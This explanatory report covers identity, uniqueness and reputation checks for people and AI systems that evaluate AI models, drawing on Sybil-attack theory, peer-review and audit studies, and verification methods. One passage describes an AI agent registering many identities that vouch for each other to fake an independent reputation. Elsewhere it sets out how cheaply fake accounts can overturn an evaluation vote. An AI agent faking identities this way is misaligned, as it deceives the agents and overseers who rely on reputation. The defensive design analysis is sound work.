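# Weighting AI Evaluators by Verified Identity and Track Record

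## What an identity and reputation layer is for

An identity and reputation layer is the part of an evaluation system that records who made each judgement, checks that one party is not posing as many, and gives more weight to evaluators who have judged well before. In AI oversight, an evaluator is any person, organisation or AI system whose judgement about an AI system counts towards a result. Evaluators judge whether one answer is better than another, whether a model is safe to release, or whether a developer has kept to its own safety rules.

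Members of the public are the most numerous evaluators. On voting sites, they read answers from two unnamed models and pick the better one, and the site turns the votes into a ranking. Paid raters mark which of two answers is better, or whether an answer breaks a rule. The developer then trains the model towards the preferred answers, so a rater's mistakes can end up in the model's behaviour. Experts such as biologists and security researchers test a model for dangerous abilities, and developers use their findings to help decide whether to release it and with which safeguards.

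Auditing firms examine the developer as well as the model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines their task as using non-public information to verify a developer's safety and security claims and to check its systems and practices against relevant standards. Legislators have started to require or reward such audits. An Illinois law signed in July 2026 requires the largest developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to the National Law Review's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. California's laws of September 2026 don't require an audit, but having one can reduce a developer's legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*.

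Researchers and developers also use AI systems as evaluators, routinely asking one language model to grade another's output. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) describes this practice as standard for assessment at scale.

These groups need different things from the layer. A ranking site collects votes from many strangers, so it mainly needs to detect when one person votes under several identities. An audit relies on a few people, so the layer needs to establish who they are, what they know and who pays them.

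### A panel of five

Suppose five evaluators decide by majority whether a model's answer breaks a safety rule. The rule forbids recommending drug doses, the answer recommends one, and all five vote that it breaks the rule. They vote through a website where anyone can open an account. An outsider who wants the model to pass opens six accounts and votes "no violation" from each. The answer now passes by six votes to five.

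The outsider would never need more than six accounts. Overturning a majority takes one account more than the margin, so if the panel had split three to two, two accounts would have been enough. The outsider therefore needs the fewest accounts when honest evaluators disagree, and those are often the cases people convene panels to decide.

When one principal controls several accounts and presents them as separate evaluators, computer scientists call the accounts Sybil identities. A principal is the person or organisation that controls and answers for an account or an AI agent. The name Sybil comes from *Sybil*, a book about a woman diagnosed with multiple personalities. An AI agent can also create Sybil identities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes an agent that registers many identities, has them vouch for one another and lets each build up a clean history. Another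 agent that checks its reputation then finds a well-reviewed business partner with many endorsements that appear independent but all trace back to one agent.

### Five meanings of "identity"

"Identity" can mean at least five things, and verifying one may reveal nothing about the others. This complicates the obvious remedy of verifying the identity of everyone who votes.

Identity can mean being a distinct person. The outsider's six accounts lack this property, called uniqueness. A system has uniqueness if each principal holds only one counted identity in it. On a panel with uniqueness, the outsider gets one vote and loses five to one, and nobody has to learn the outsider's name. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) describes a scheme in which an issuer, such as a government, gives each person at most one digital credential. The holder can prove to a website that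 they have a credential without showing which one it is. The website sees only a pseudonym that is valid on that site, and it can detect a second sign-up with the same credential. The paper also explains that the usual substitutes, such as phone numbers, email addresses and even hardware keys, are not scarce enough to show that two holders are different people.

Uniqueness only limits the number of votes. *Clear Human Web* (2026), a design for tokens of this kind, acknowledges that a token shows only that some person vouches for the software making a request. That person may be reading the page or may have let a program control the software. On a panel of five verified humans, chatbots could therefore be casting all five votes.

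Identity can also mean being the same party as last time. A track record requires this, because otherwise nobody can tell which past judgements are an evaluator's own. Cryptographic signatures make this easy. An evaluator signs each judgement with a secret key, and anyone can use the matching public key to check that the same holder signed them all. This gives the evaluator a lasting pseudonym without revealing their legal name. But creating a new key takes almost no effort, so the outsider can hold six as easily as one, and an evaluator with a bad record can drop the old key and start again, which is known as whitewashing.

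A legal name serves a different purpose, which is to allow consequences outside the system. A regulator can fine a named firm, and a client can sue it. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) summarises a California law under which every AI auditor must register with a state agency and display a unique registration number. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the agency can remove an auditor from the register. The engrossed text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each audit report to list the people who worked on it and carry the lead auditor's signature. Requiring legal names from public voters could do harm, because some people will speak only if nobody can trace their words to them. Legal names also do not guarantee that firms have different owners, because one owner can set up several companies.

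Evaluators also need to be qualified. Five distinct, named people who know nothing about medicine may still misjudge an answer about drug doses. The usual evidence of qualification is a credential, a statement signed by an issuer that its holder has some property, such as a licence or a degree. The Illinois text calls for demonstrated competence, including experience of employing or contracting people with technical expertise in the safety of advanced models. Brundage and colleagues propose an accreditation programme for auditors, with tiers and specialist endorsements. A credential can keep an unqualified outsider off the panel, but it dates from the day of the examination, and only a track record can show how well the holder has judged since.

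The last meaning, being independent of others, is the hardest to check, partly because it covers both money, the familiar worry, and mistakes. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the California legislator behind the state's two auditor laws, points out in Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) that independent evaluators sign contracts with the companies whose products they evaluate. The Illinois text forbids the auditor and developer to hold a financial interest in each other, and it forbids payment that depends on the result, but the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues want companies and auditors to disclose their financial ties and require cooling-off periods when staff move between them, and they call for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors.

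Evaluators with no money at stake can still make the same mistakes on the same cases. Statisticians call these correlated errors, and they make agreement weaker evidence than it seems. Kohli had nine language models from seven model families judge how pairs of sentences relate, for example whether one follows from the other, and compared their verdicts with the majority view of 100 human annotators per item. The nine models together carried about as much information as two independent voters. On the main dataset, their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single model. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a milder effect, with ten AI judges carrying about as much information as three and a half independent ones. No identity check would have caught the correlated errors, because Kohli's nine models really were different models.

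### Why strangers cannot prove that they are distinct

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (Microsoft Research, 2002) showed that, under realistic conditions, an open system can't reliably stop one participant from posing as many without a central authority to vouch for identities. Designers of open systems have long hoped to avoid relying on an authority that issues one credential per person, because it is slow to build and gains power over everyone who needs a credential.

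Douceur wrote about networks of computers that share work among strangers, but his argument also applies to voters. His model distinguishes entities, the real parties, from the identities they present to others. In the panel's terms, these are principals and accounts. Entities exchange only messages, so the organiser of a vote sees accounts and never the parties behind them. The model otherwise favours the defender, because every message arrives and nobody can block anyone else's. The negative result is stronger because the defence fails even under these conditions.

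Without a trusted agency to consult, an organiser can learn about a stranger only by testing them or by relying on other strangers to vouch for them.

A test can show directly that two accounts belong to two parties only if it requires something that one party could not do alone. The organiser might send each account its own puzzle with a short deadline. In Douceur's version, the account receives a random number and must find other numbers to join to it, so that putting the combination through a hash function (which scrambles any input into a fixed-length string of bits) gives a result ending in *n* zeros. The only known method is trial and error. The work doubles each time *n* goes up by one, while checking a solution takes a single step.

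Computers differ in power, so the puzzle has to be easy enough for the least well-equipped honest evaluator to solve in the time allowed. A party with ρ times that evaluator's computing power can solve ρ puzzles (rounded down) in the same time, and so gets that many accounts accepted. If one panel member votes from an old laptop, an outsider with six times its power can keep six accounts. A harder puzzle would not help, because it would shut out the panel member with the laptop first.

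Timing matters even more. If the organiser tests accounts as they sign up over a week, the outsider can use the same machine to solve Monday's puzzle and then Tuesday's, so the puzzles limit the number of accounts only if the organiser tests them all at the same moment. The organiser can partly avoid this requirement by giving each account a large file of random data to store and repeatedly asking for excerpts from it. But this works only if the file takes up most of the evaluator's disk, which leaves little room for anything else.

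Vouching has these faults too, along with others of its own. Suppose the panel accepts any account that two accepted accounts vouch for. An outsider who gets two accounts through the puzzle can then use them to vouch for as many more as they like. Even an outsider with one weak machine can get more than one account accepted if the honest evaluators run their tests at different times. The outsider shows account A to two of the five honest evaluators on Monday and account B to the other three on Tuesday, so each account gets the two vouchers it needs. In general, the number of accounts an outsider can get accepted this way is the number of honest evaluators divided by the number of vouchers required, rounded down.

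Douceur concludes that, without an authority, strangers can establish that they are distinct only under three conditions. All parties must have nearly the same resources. Everyone must test every account in the system at the same time. Where accounts vouch for others, the number required to vouch for an account must exceed the number of dishonest parties in the system. He argues that in a large system, one can neither assume these conditions nor create them.

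The argument applies only to large groups. Five colleagues who have met in person, for example, don't need puzzles. The argument also leaves open whether people hold some resource in nearly equal amounts. Human attention looked like one for a while, and a CAPTCHA, the distorted-letter test on many websites, in effect tests for it by requiring a few seconds of attention per account. Adler and colleagues report that AI systems can now solve these puzzles, so a test of attention has the same weakness as a test of computing power, which is that some people can pass it far more times than others. Their own scheme relies on the observation that AI cannot pass for a person offline, so it needs an issuer whom others trust to do the offline check.

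Some systems depend on such an authority without their designers realizing it. Douceur gives the example of a storage network that derived each machine's identity partly from its internet address. The network relied on the body that allocates addresses, and he warned that a proposed privacy feature in a newer address format would undo much of the protection. A voting site that allows one account per phone number similarly relies on phone companies, which never promised to issue only one number per person.

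### Cost and damage

Douceur's result concerns proof that identities are distinct. A designer can still make false identities harder to create or limit what they achieve, which may be enough for many purposes. Douceur's own puzzle, when the organiser tests everyone at once, limits each party to a number of accounts proportional to its computing power. For a similar case, he calculates that if a system can tolerate a fraction φ of false accounts, and each dishonest party can hold *g* accounts, then it can tolerate a fraction φ/*g* of dishonest parties. For example, a poll that survives 30% false accounts would survive 5% dishonest voters with six accounts each. Douceur allows that this is acceptable for some systems, but it is not acceptable for the panel of five, which a single dishonest party can overturn.

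Cost still matters even where an authority exists, because people can sell or rent out their credentials. *Clear Human Web* allows each person a fixed number of identities per site and period. It acknowledges that this only puts a price on renting, and that how many identities one person can obtain depends on what they cost and who will sell them.

Limiting the damage means making extra accounts useless to their owner. Kleros, an online arbitration service, selects jurors in proportion to the money they have staked. *SoK* (2026), a survey of infrastructure for AI agents that trade with one another, notes that splitting a fixed stake among many accounts therefore gains nothing. The drawback is that richer jurors carry more weight, whether or not they judge better. *AgentValve* (2026), which deals with payments between AI agents, caps the trust that honest agents extend to a part of the network,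 so any false identities there share a fixed amount, however many there are. On the panel, if the five trusted an outsider with one vote's worth of influence, the outsider's six accounts would have a sixth of a vote each.

The designer of such a layer works in a fixed order, because each step uses the output of the one before. The first step is to check identity, which includes deciding which of the five properties the task requires. The second is to record each judgement and tie it to its author firmly enough that neither the author nor the organiser can change it later. The third is to score the records against what turned out to be true and turn the scores into weights, so that a panel member who is usually right counts for more than one who guesses. The last is to test the weights against false identities. This test is necessary even if the weights work well among honest evaluators, because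 many weighting rules reward an evaluator for splitting into several. For the panel, the designer would let the outsider back in with six accounts, count the weighted votes, and see whether the answer about drug doses passes again.

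## Whether making evaluators answerable improves their judgements

An identity and reputation layer could improve oversight in two ways. The organiser can use the records to favour evaluators who have judged well, and evaluators may take more care because they know the records exist. If the second effect occurs, a designer could get it simply by attaching names to judgements. Evidence on whether it does comes from three professions. Medical journals asked reviewers to sign their reviews, financial regulators made audit partners sign or disclose their names, and researchers in India changed who chose, paid and checked the auditors of polluting factories.

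### Signed peer review

Peer reviewers do much the same job as expert evaluators of AI. They read someone else's work, look for faults and recommend a verdict. Journals have traditionally kept reviewers' names from the author.

The BMJ, a British medical journal, tested signed reviews in early 1998. Van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues (1999), in *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews and on reviewers' recommendations*, took 125 consecutive papers and had editors choose two reviewers for each. One of the two, chosen at random, had to agree to be named to the author. Two editors, who did not know which reviewer that was, then scored both reviews from 1 to 5 on seven items, such as how well the reviewer discussed the paper's method. Named reviewers averaged 3.09 and anonymous ones 3.06. The trial was large enough to detect a gap of 0.4, the smallest the researchers considered important.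 The two groups also spent similar amounts of time on their reviews, and their recommendations did not differ significantly. The only clear difference was that 35% of reviewers declined when the journal wanted to name them, compared with 23% of the others, and this only just reached statistical significance.

The scoring method measured how thorough and constructive a review was, but not whether the reviewer was right, and this limit matters for AI oversight. Van Rooyen and colleagues cite an earlier trial that came closer to measuring accuracy, in which 221 reviewers commented on the same paper. Reviewers whose names were given to the authors were no better at finding the paper's errors.

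The British Journal of Psychiatry had a more favourable result. Its editor asked 322 reviewers to let authors see their names, and 245 agreed. The journal then randomly chose which of their reviews would be signed. Signed reviews averaged 3.35 on the same scale and unsigned ones 3.14, about half the difference the researchers had set as important. *Retrospective analysis of the quality of reports by author-suggested and non-author-suggested reviewers* found a similar gap of about 5% between a journal with named reviewers and one with anonymous reviewers, although two journals can differ in many other ways.

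Signing also made verdicts much milder at the psychiatry journal, where reviewers recommended rejecting 18% of papers when they signed and 33% when they did not. Nobody established how many of the papers deserved rejection, so the signed verdicts may have been fairer or just more lenient. The reviews became slightly more thorough, but for a panel that decides whether a model is safe to release, the verdict matters more than the thoroughness of the review.

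The BMJ later made signing its normal practice and tested the effect of telling reviewers that their signed reports might appear on its website. Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010), in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might*, compared 471 papers. Reviewers in both groups signed their reports to the author, so the trial tested only the effect of possible publication. Reviewers who were told of this possibility spent an average of 182 minutes on their reviews, compared with 157 for the others, but the quality scores hardly differed.

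Of the 1,039 people the BMJ approached for that trial, 55% declined before learning which group their paper was in, so the figure does not measure the effect of publication. The trial therefore covered only people who accepted that their reviews might be published, and the researchers suspect that such people may have been more careful reviewers to begin with. The psychiatry journal found some support for this, as reviewers who had refused to sign wrote lower-scoring reviews than those who had agreed, even when those who had agreed stayed anonymous. A rule that drives some evaluators away may therefore raise the average quality without making anyone more careful.

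Publishing reviewers' judgements deters them less when they don't have to be named. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) examined 18,525 reviews at five journals before and during a pilot in which the journals published the reports. Publication did not significantly reduce referees' willingness to review. *The present and future of peer review* treats publishing reviews and signing them as separate reforms, and a designer can likewise publish evaluators' verdicts under pseudonyms.

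In both BMJ trials, authors also scored the reviews before they knew whether the journal would accept their paper. In the first, authors gave an average of 3.20 to reviews that recommended publication and 2.65 to those that recommended rejection, while editors' scores barely differed between the two groups. In the second, authors scored reviews that recommended rejection 0.6 points lower than editors did. If a journal built reputation scores from authors' ratings, reviewers could improve theirs by recommending publication. AI auditors would have the same incentive if their reputations depended on ratings from the developers they audit.

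### Signatures in financial audits

When an accounting firm audits a company's accounts, one partner leads the work and takes responsibility for it. In some countries, including the United Kingdom, that partner must sign the audit report personally. In the United States, firms have had to disclose the partner's name since January 2017. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024), supporters of the US rule expected partners to feel more accountable and investors to judge them by their track records. Opponents replied that internal controls and outside oversight already kept partners careful.

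Researchers cannot observe the quality of an audit directly, so they look for signs of it in the accounts. One sign is abnormal accruals, accounting adjustments larger than a company's business would explain. Managers can use these adjustments to move profit from one year to another, and a strict auditor should allow less of this.

Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared UK companies before and after the signature rule, and with matched companies in the United States and other European countries. Afterwards, abnormal accruals fell and fewer companies reported profits that met an earnings threshold. Both changes are consistent with stricter audits. Audit fees also rose. Liu (2017), in *Does the Requirement of an Engagement Partner Signature Improve Financial Analysts' Information Environment*, found that analysts of UK companies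 had better information after the rule, partly because of better audits.

The US results were weaker. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) compared companies whose audit reports came out in the first five months of the rule with the same companies a year earlier. Several measures of quality had improved. Because they might have improved anyway, the study subtracted the change over the same period at companies that the rule should not have affected. One such group had already been naming its partners at shareholder meetings, and another had received its audit reports just before the rule began. After this correction, the only one of nine quality measures to show a significant effect was how promptly companies recognised bad news in their earnings. Fees rose by about 4% relative to the first comparison group but not significantly relative to the second.

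Differences in method explain much of the disagreement among US studies. Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash (2019), in *Audit partner identification and characteristics*, found a significant increase in audit quality in the first year of the rule, but Cunningham and colleagues point out that their study compared that year with the previous one, without a comparison group unaffected by the rule. Method explains less of the difference between the two countries, because Carcello and Li also used comparison companies.

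The UK and US rules differ. A UK partner signs the report in their own name, whereas a US partner still signs in the firm's name. The US partner is named in a separate online form, up to 35 days after the report reaches the securities regulator. Cunningham and colleagues note that this removes any psychological effect of signing. They also note that US auditors already faced more lawsuits and closer supervision than auditors elsewhere, so the rule had less to add. The signature is probably not the whole explanation, though. When the Netherlands introduced one, researchers who used the United Kingdom as a comparison found no substantial change in audit quality. *Impact of the disclosure of audit engagement partners on audit quality* describes the evidence from outside the United States as mixed. The Illinois law on AI audits resembles the UK rule more than the US one because it requires the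 lead auditor's signature on the report, but these results give little reason to expect much from the signature.

Naming can also make auditors more cautious without making them more accurate. Auditors add a "going concern" warning to a report when they doubt that the company will survive. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that auditors issued more of these warnings after the US rule, and that more of them were false alarms. The psychiatry reviewers, by contrast, had moved towards milder verdicts. One explanation for both results is that each group moved towards the verdict less likely to get it into trouble, since rejecting a paper may anger a colleague and an auditor who fails to warn about a collapsing company may have to answer to its investors.

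Disclosing names also lets outsiders look for conflicts of interest. Australia has required disclosure of the audit partner's name since the 1970s. CPA Practice Advisor (2017) reports on an Australian study that traced networks of ties between auditors and clients by combining partners' names with audit fees and the membership of companies' audit committees, the groups of directors who oversee the audit. Where an auditor relied heavily on fees from such a network, the probability of a going-concern warning was about 3.3%, compared with 7.3% elsewhere. The study could not have found this association without the partners' names, though the association does not prove that the ties made auditors less likely to issue warnings.

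### Whom evaluators answer to, and for what

*Accounting for the effects of accountability* (Lerner and Tetlock, 1999) reviews psychological research on people who expect to justify their judgements to others. Expecting to do so can reduce bias, have no effect on it or make it worse, depending on several features of the arrangement.

The effect of accountability depends partly on whether evaluators know what their audience wants to hear. If they don't know the audience's views, they tend to examine the evidence from several sides, because they have to prepare for objections from any direction. If they do know, the easiest course is to agree. *Do the Right Thing* found that accountability did not always lead advertising professionals in a simulated meeting about an advertisement to emphasise the most accurate information, and could lead them to emphasise what was acceptable to the people they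 answered to. Peer reviewers who sign their reviews know that the author hopes for acceptance, and auditors know that the client who hired them hopes for a clean report. Raters whom the organiser scores by agreement with the majority can similarly aim for whatever they expect most others to say.

The effect of answerability also depends on whether evaluators answer for their procedure or for the outcome. Those who answer for the procedure have to show that they considered the evidence properly, even if the verdict later proves wrong, while those who answer for the outcome are judged only on the result. In the experiments that Lerner and Tetlock reviewed, answering for the procedure tended to encourage people to weigh the evidence even-handedly, while answering for the outcome could make them defend a choice they had already made. Timing also matters, because people who learn only after making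 a judgement that they must justify it mostly look for arguments in its favour.

This is awkward for a reputation layer, because a track record measures outcomes. A score based on past accuracy helps the organiser decide whom to trust, but it may not make anyone think harder. On the panel of five that judges the answer about drug doses, the organiser could ask each member to record which medical source they checked before showing them how the others voted. Members would then answer for their procedure while this could still affect their judgement, without knowing which verdict the organiser hoped for.

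### Re-checks and independence in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories with high pollution potential must submit a yearly audit of their emissions. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The auditors were already answerable in principle, because the state regulator certified every audit team and could withdraw certificates from auditors who filed inaccurate reports. It also required team members to hold relevant degrees and renewed certificates every two years.

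Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these safeguards had largely failed. They had engineering colleges repeat auditors' measurements at the same sites soon afterwards. For airborne particles, auditors reported 7% of factories above the legal limit, while the colleges found 59%. Auditors placed 73% of factories between 75% and 100% of the limit, but the colleges found only 19% in that range. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance. Factories paid an average of 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the researchers estimated that a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the sample, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were presumably inventing readings because their fees did not cover the cost of taking them.

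The researchers and the regulator then changed the system for about half of 473 factories, chosen at random, over two years. The change had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
- A central pool paid the auditor a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Engineering colleges re-checked a random 20% of readings. Auditors knew the probability but not which readings the colleges would repeat.
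- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The researchers took the difference between each audit reading and its re-check, divided it by the usual spread of readings for that pollutant, and averaged the results. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report a false pass. The factories responded by cutting average emissions by 0.21 standard deviations, mostly at the dirtiest factories. Some false reporting remained. Auditors still placed 39% of their particle readings just under the limit, while 14% of the colleges' readings fell there.

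Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 firms active in the second year. When the researchers compared each firm only with itself, auditors still reported more truthfully under the new system. Each firm had the same name, certificates and skills under both systems, so these can't explain the difference.

The Gujarat reform changed three incentives that naming the auditor leaves in place. First, when the factory chooses the auditor, an honest auditor can lose the client to a more lenient one. A public reputation may even make this worse, because clients will look for lenient auditors. Random assignment made a reputation for leniency worthless. Second, when the client sets the fee, auditors compete on price, and the cheapest audit is one where nobody measures anything. The fixed fee removed that pressure. Third, when nobody repeats the measurements, a false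 report looks the same as a true one, even with a name on it. The re-checks gave auditors reason to expect that false reports would be discovered, and under the pay rule the most accurate auditors earned 17,500 rupees more per audit than the least accurate.

The experiment cannot show how much each part contributed, because the researchers introduced the first three together and added the last for every auditor in the reformed system. They have non-experimental evidence that accuracy pay helped by itself. They also argue that the parts depend on one another, because factories could still pay auditors on the side if fees rose without re-checks, and auditors who wanted to be hired again would still have a reason to be lenient if re-checks came without random assignment. A second team with the same instruments could also measure the same chimney about ten days later, an advantage that many evaluations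 of AI lack.

### Naming alone, and what has to go with it

If a designer only adds names, some evaluators will probably leave and the rest will spend somewhat longer on each judgement. Their verdicts may also shift towards whatever they find safer. *The academic impact of Open Science*, which reviews studies of named peer review, finds neutral to positive effects on review quality, but none of the trials showed that named reviewers were more often right. Losing evaluators would matter most in a small field such as AI safety testing, where an expert who criticises a developer may later want to work for it. A pseudonym would protect that expert and still give the organiser a record to check.

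Evaluators still need names, or at least lasting pseudonyms, because a re-check can only affect them if the organiser knows whose judgement failed. The cheapest re-check for paid raters is the gold item, a test case with a known answer mixed into the ordinary work. Like the colleges' visits in Gujarat, gold items work best if raters know how common they are but cannot recognise them. A developer that pays raters to train its model usually wants them to be accurate, so their independence is less of a concern than that of auditors.

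An auditor who judges the developer itself must be independent and have its work re-checked. The Illinois law lets the developer choose its auditor, so a firm known for leniency can still expect repeat business. Under the Gujarat model, a regulator would assign the auditor and pay it a fixed fee from a pool that developers contribute to. A public register of auditors, such as California's, helps to remove bad firms only after someone has found their failures.

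Some parts of an AI audit are easy to repeat. A second team with access to the same model can ask it the same questions about drug doses and compare the answers with the auditor's report. Deciding whether a developer's safeguards are adequate, however, takes judgement, and two teams with the same training may make the same mistake. The organiser can therefore choose auditors with different methods for that part and require each to record its reasons before seeing the other's conclusion.

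## Checking that evaluators are real, distinct and qualified

A failed re-check has no consequence for an evaluator who can open a new account the same afternoon, so the organiser has to find out who is behind each account before scoring anyone. The available checks range from a text message to an iris scan, and they differ in strictness and in what they prove. A phone check shows that someone controls a number, a passport check shows who they are, and an iris scan can show that they have not enrolled before. Only a licence or past work indicates whether they can judge a drug dose.

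### Phone numbers, email addresses and bank cards

Many sites text a one-time code to each new user's phone number, and the user types it in. This shows that the user could read a message sent to that number at that moment. The check costs little and takes an honest user less than a minute. Email verification works the same way with a link, but it proves less because one person can open any number of free addresses.

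Sellers receive these codes by text message and pass them on to customers, who then need no phone. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* describes "SIM farms" that mass-produce fake accounts for scammers. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a verification on more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. According to The Star's *How much does an army of bots cost?* (2025), the average price was $1.02 for WhatsApp and $0.89 for Telegram, but $0.12 for Amazon, $0.10 for X and Instagram and $0.08 for Facebook. WhatsApp and Telegram show the number to other users, which presumably makes buyers care more about the country it comes from.

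The outsider who wants to overturn the panel of five could verify six accounts at ten cents each, for 60 cents in total. A larger electorate isn't much safer if the vote is close. Suppose 2,000 people have compared two models on a ranking site and prefer the first by 1,040 to 960. Another 81 votes for the second model would reverse the result, and verifying that many accounts would cost $8.10 at Instagram's price or $82.62 at WhatsApp's. These sums cover only the phone check. If the site counted votes only from accounts with months of ordinary activity, the outsider would also have to pay for that activity.

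Phone checks exclude people who have no phone of their own and deter those who do not want to share a number that companies can use to track them across sites.

Requiring a card payment provides some evidence of identity, since banks identify their customers. But the site may learn only that the card works, and one customer can hold several cards. Adler and colleagues point out that virtual cards have weakened this check further, and they object to making people pay to take part in a discussion. A payment requirement also excludes people without bank accounts. Payment details are more useful when the organiser pays the raters, because it can notice if several ask to be paid into the same bank account, although a determined cheat can borrow accounts from friends.

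### Documents, faces and personal visits

In a remote document check, the applicant photographs a passport or driving licence and then their own face, and software or a clerk compares the two. If the check works, the organiser learns a legal name and has some evidence that its owner was in front of the camera. Adler and colleagues doubt that it will keep working, because AI tools can produce images of false documents and faces that pass, and criminals can buy photographs of real people holding their passports. Adler and colleagues cite a case in which even a video call failed to expose an impostor, and they ask standards bodies to reconsider how much to trust selfies.

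A genuine document doesn't show that its holder hasn't already enrolled, so the site has to compare each applicant with everyone on its books. Document numbers aren't enough for this, because one person may have both a passport and a driving licence. The site therefore has to keep names and dates of birth, or something derived from them, and a leak would expose its evaluators. People without current documents can't take part, and some people who have them will refuse to provide them.

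When an applicant appears in person, a trained official can handle the document and see the face directly instead of through a camera, and AI cannot yet pass for a person offline. The official can still miss a good forgery or take a bribe. The main drawback is the expense, since the organiser has to pay for premises and staff and the applicant has to travel. That expense is reasonable for a panel of five but not for a website with a million voters. Requiring a meeting also excludes people who live far away or cannot travel.

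The *Digital Identity Guidelines* (SP 800-63-4, 2025) from NIST, the US standards agency, offer a common scale for these checks. They define three identity assurance levels for "identity proofing", the process in which an applicant gives evidence of who they are to the organisation that will issue their login.

- At level 1, the organisation collects evidence of identity, checks the details against a credible source and takes basic steps to link them to the applicant.
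- Level 2 requires stronger evidence and a firmer link, for example a comparison between the applicant's face and the photograph on the document. The applicant can still do this remotely.
- Level 3 requires a session on site with a trained agent, who also collects a biometric such as a photograph or fingerprint.

These levels grade only the confidence that an applicant is the person they claim to be. They do not limit how many votes that person gets. An issuer can find duplicates in its own records, but someone who enrols with two issuers gets two valid logins at level 2. The guidelines separately grade authentication, which is the check at each later login. If an evaluator proved their identity in person but protects the account with a weak password, a thief may still get into it.

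### One credential per person

Adler and colleagues propose personhood credentials, which are limited to one per person. The issuer must check at enrolment whether the applicant already has one, and later renew or re-check credentials to limit transfer and theft. The credentials must also prevent anyone from linking the holder's uses across sites, even if the issuer and the sites pool their records. A reputation layer built on these credentials therefore can't carry an evaluator's record from one site to another unless the evaluator chooses to reveal the link.

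The limit is one credential *per issuer*. Adler and colleagues want several issuers, so that no single organisation can shut a person out of online life, and they accept that each person could then hold a small number of credentials. This still stops one person from posing as thousands, but a few extra credentials can decide a vote on a small panel. If the panel of five accepted credentials from six issuers, an outsider who qualified with all six could cast six votes and win. A panel that needs strict uniqueness has to agree on one issuer or require evaluators to show that no two of their credentials belong to the same person, which gives up some of the privacy.

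An issuer also has to decide how to recognise someone who has enrolled before. A government can use its tax register, but this excludes people who are not on it. An issuer without such a register can use biometrics, but this is much harder than the face comparison in a document check, because the issuer must compare each newcomer with everyone already enrolled rather than with one photograph, and each comparison adds to the chance of error.

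If software wrongly matches two different people with probability *f*, the probability that a newcomer wrongly matches at least one of *N* enrolled people is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N*. If *f* is one in ten million, a document check would almost never make this mistake. A uniqueness check against a million people would wrongly turn away about 9.5% of newcomers, and one against ten million people would turn away about 63%. The issuer can demand a closer match before rejecting anyone, but then more people will manage to enrol twice.

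Because of this arithmetic, World ID, the best-known biometric scheme, uses irises, which distinguish people far more reliably than faces do. Tools for Humanity, which Sam Altman co-founded, launched it in 2023 as Worldcoin. The applicant looks into a metal sphere called the Orb, which photographs their eyes and turns the iris pattern into a numerical code. The system compares this code with those of everyone already enrolled and, if none matches closely, registers a key held on the applicant's phone. The applicant can then prove to a website that they are on the register without showing which entry is theirs.

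Regulators have repeatedly restricted the scheme. Kenya suspended enrolment in August 2023, and its High Court ordered the deletion of Kenyans' data in May 2025. Spain's data protection agency ordered a halt in March 2024 after complaints that the company scanned minors and made it difficult to withdraw consent. In December 2024 the Bavarian authority, which leads the case for the European Union, ordered the company to offer data deletion that complies with EU law, and the company appealed. Brazil's regulator barred the company in January 2025 from paying people for scans, saying that payment could distort their consent.

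The Bavarian dispute matters for any uniqueness check because a person who leaves can enrol again as someone new, with a second vote or a clean record, if the issuer erases all data about them. To prevent this, the issuer has to keep some information derived from their body. World's operators now split each iris code among several organisations, none of which can read it alone, and argue that this makes the data anonymous. An organiser that accepted only World ID would exclude evaluators who object to the scan or are in places where the company can't enrol people.

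The European Union's digital identity wallet relies on governments instead. A 2024 regulation obliges each member state to offer at least one wallet, free and voluntary, by the end of 2026. As of October 2026, that deadline is less than three months away, so an organiser cannot yet assume that every European evaluator has a wallet. The wallet lets its holder show a single fact, such as being over 18, and use a pseudonym where no law requires a legal name. Adler and colleagues count it among the projects that share their aims. However, it does not automatically ensure that each person has only one account, because pseudonyms that a holder can create at will do not show whether two accounts have the same owner. A voting site would need either a pseudonym that stays fixed for each holder on that site or the holder's identity data.

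### Rented, sold and stolen credentials

A credential records that an issuer once checked a person. Someone who presents it to a website later shows that they have access to the right key or phone, but not that they are the person the issuer checked. The holder may have sold the phone, or a thief may have copied the key.

Renting is harder to prevent because the holder cooperates. Even if the phone requires a fingerprint before each login, the holder can supply it and then hand the open session to someone else. Adler and colleagues expect "authentication farms" to appear wherever a site lets one credential open many accounts. People would verify the accounts and pass them to AI systems, much as bots now send CAPTCHAs to human workers who solve them for a fraction of a cent. The paper cites a rough estimate that the underground trade in account registration was worth between $4.8 million and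 $128.1 million a year in 2022.

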